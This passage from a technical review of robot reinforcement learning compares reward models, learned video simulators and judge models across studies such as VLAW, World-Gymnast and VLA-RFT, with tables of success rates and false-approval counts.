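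The tests on real robots gave larger gains, but they didn't use PPO. For each of four tasks, the starting policy made 60 attempts, and the progress scorer rated up to 10 images from each attempt. The policy then trained by imitation on its better attempts. The best were repeated in the training data, good ones were cut off shortly after their highest score, and poor ones were left out.

| Task | Starting policy | Scored by Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning | Scored by the fine-tuned model |
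| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials, so a difference of less than about 18 points between two policies could easily be chance. The fine-tuned scorer's gains on the can and the drawer are that small, though the policy improved on all four tasks. The scorer without fine-tuning had a clearer effect on the drawer task, where its bad choice of examples made the policy much worse. If the starting policy did as badly in practice on the tissue task as it did in the test, only about five of its 60 attempts succeeded, yet either scorer found enough good material to fix it.

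### Adding a learned simulator

A third learned network, called a *world model*, can let the policy practice without using the robot. It predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. The policy can act inside these predicted videos, and a judge can score the results. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a world model to the stages and improved it along with the policy.

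They used a single robot arm and five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, erasing marks, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. The policy was again π0.5, fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations of each kind. The simulator was Ctrl-World, a video model that had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings. Each round had four steps:

1. The policy makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and a person labels each as a success or a failure.
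2. The simulator trains on these attempts together with its original recordings. In the first round, Qwen3-VL also trains on the labels so that it can judge success.
3. The policy makes 500 simulated attempts at each kind of task, and Qwen3-VL watches the videos and picks out the successes.
4. The policy trains by imitation on the successful attempts, both real and simulated.

After two rounds and a total of 500 real attempts, average success had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, a gain of 40.8 points (the abstract gives 39.2). A policy trained only on its successful real attempts, with the same number of attempts, reached 75.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on successful real attempts, and the simulator added the other 11.6 points. Each success rate comes from 50 trials per task. On the drawing task, halving the simulated attempts or leaving out the real ones made the result worse.

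### How a simulator learns to expect success

VLAW also gives a clear example of a fault passing between stages. Robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations and show few objects slipping away, so a simulator trained on them learns to predict that a robot reaching for an object will usually get hold of it.

To measure this, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded movements in the simulator and compared the predicted outcome with the real one. They used 50 clips in which the robot touched something, 30 successes and 20 failures.

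| Extra training for the simulator | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 46 would succeed in reality, as with the starting policy. At these error rates, the simulator trained only on experts would show about 73 successes, including 30 movements that would actually fail, and the next stage would train the policy to imitate all 73. With the policy's own attempts in its training data, the simulator would show about 43 successes, of which 3 would be false. Although the sample is small, the drop from 11 false successes to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. The harm to the policy is an inference, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy in the over-optimistic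 simulator.

A better judge can't correct this fault, because the judge's only input is the simulated video. If the video shows a successful grasp, the judge is right to approve it. The judge, Qwen3-VL, had a similar fault. When Guo and colleagues asked it for a plain yes or no, it approved 8 of 18 failed attempts. They therefore accepted an attempt only when Qwen3-VL gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which substantially reduced the false approvals.

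The cause is poor coverage, as with the invented quotation, and the remedy is similar. Researchers collect the current policy's mistakes and retrain the network whose training data did not cover them.

### Two other uses of learned simulators

Sharma and colleagues' World-Gymnast uses reinforcement learning inside the simulator instead of imitating the successes. A VLA policy acts in the predicted videos, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether each attempt succeeded, and GRPO updates the policy. The policy outputs its movements as tokens, so GRPO can calculate their probabilities.

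World-Gymnast raised a real robot's success rate at putting a toy eggplant into a blue sink from 4% to 72%. Fine-tuning the same starting policy on successful simulated attempts raised it to only 10%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that errors in the simulator and the judge harm imitation more, while reinforcement learning benefits from exploring. This is consistent with VLAW, which improved its simulator with the policy's own attempts before using it for imitation. World-Gymnast's gains varied by task, and success at closing a drawer stayed at 62%.

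*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) removed the judge. Its simulator plays the policy's movements and an expert's movements from the same starting image, and the reward is higher when the two videos look more alike. Because both videos come from the simulator, any blur or distortion it introduces tends to affect both. After only 400 updates with GRPO, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, rose from 86.6% to 91.1%. But a policy can't get a higher reward by finding a better method than the expert's. Li and colleagues suggest a learned reward model as one way to remove this limit.

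### Which networks share weights, and which share data

Developers of language models often build the reward model from a model related to the policy, but only one of these robot systems builds it from the policy's own SFT run.

| System | Source of the reward | Weights shared with the policy | Training data shared with the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Predicted steps remaining | Yes, from the same SFT run | The demonstrations |
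| Amin and colleagues (π\*0.6) | Human labels, with a value function to judge each action | No | Demonstrations and the policy's attempts |
| Wu and colleagues (Large Reward Models) | Progress scores from Qwen3-VL | No | None reported |
| Guo and colleagues (VLAW) | Success judgements from Qwen3-VL | No | The policy's attempts |
| Sharma and colleagues (World-Gymnast) | Success judgements from GPT-4o | No | None reported |
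| Li and colleagues (VLA-RFT) | Likeness to an expert's movements | No reward model | Not applicable |

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained one network as both policy and reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to do with GPT-2. The earlier attempt may have failed because labels were scarce. Every moment of a robot demonstration provides both a movement to imitate and a number of steps to predict, so the two kinds of training can stay in balance. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a separate frozen copy of the network computes the reward.

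Using separate networks has practical advantages for robots. Amin and colleagues' value function is much smaller than their policy, so they could run it during policy training with little extra computation. Wu and colleagues could use the same scorer for different robots. But none of these studies compares two equally good reward models that differ only in whether they share the policy's weights, so they don't show which arrangement is better.

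Separate weights also can't supply information that the cameras miss. In the peg task, the cameras didn't show the bottom of the socket, and a reward model from another family would have received the same images. A person standing beside the robot can look from another angle, which is one reason to keep some human labels even when a model can score most attempts.

Researchers are also looking for better ways to teach reward models about failure. Wu and colleagues cite several reward models from July and August 2026, including DenseReward, which learns from artificially created failures, and Dream2Reward, which learns from successful demonstrations alone. If DenseReward's artificial failures resemble real ones, they could give a reward model some of the information VLAW obtained from 50 attempts at each task, before the robot has failed at any task.
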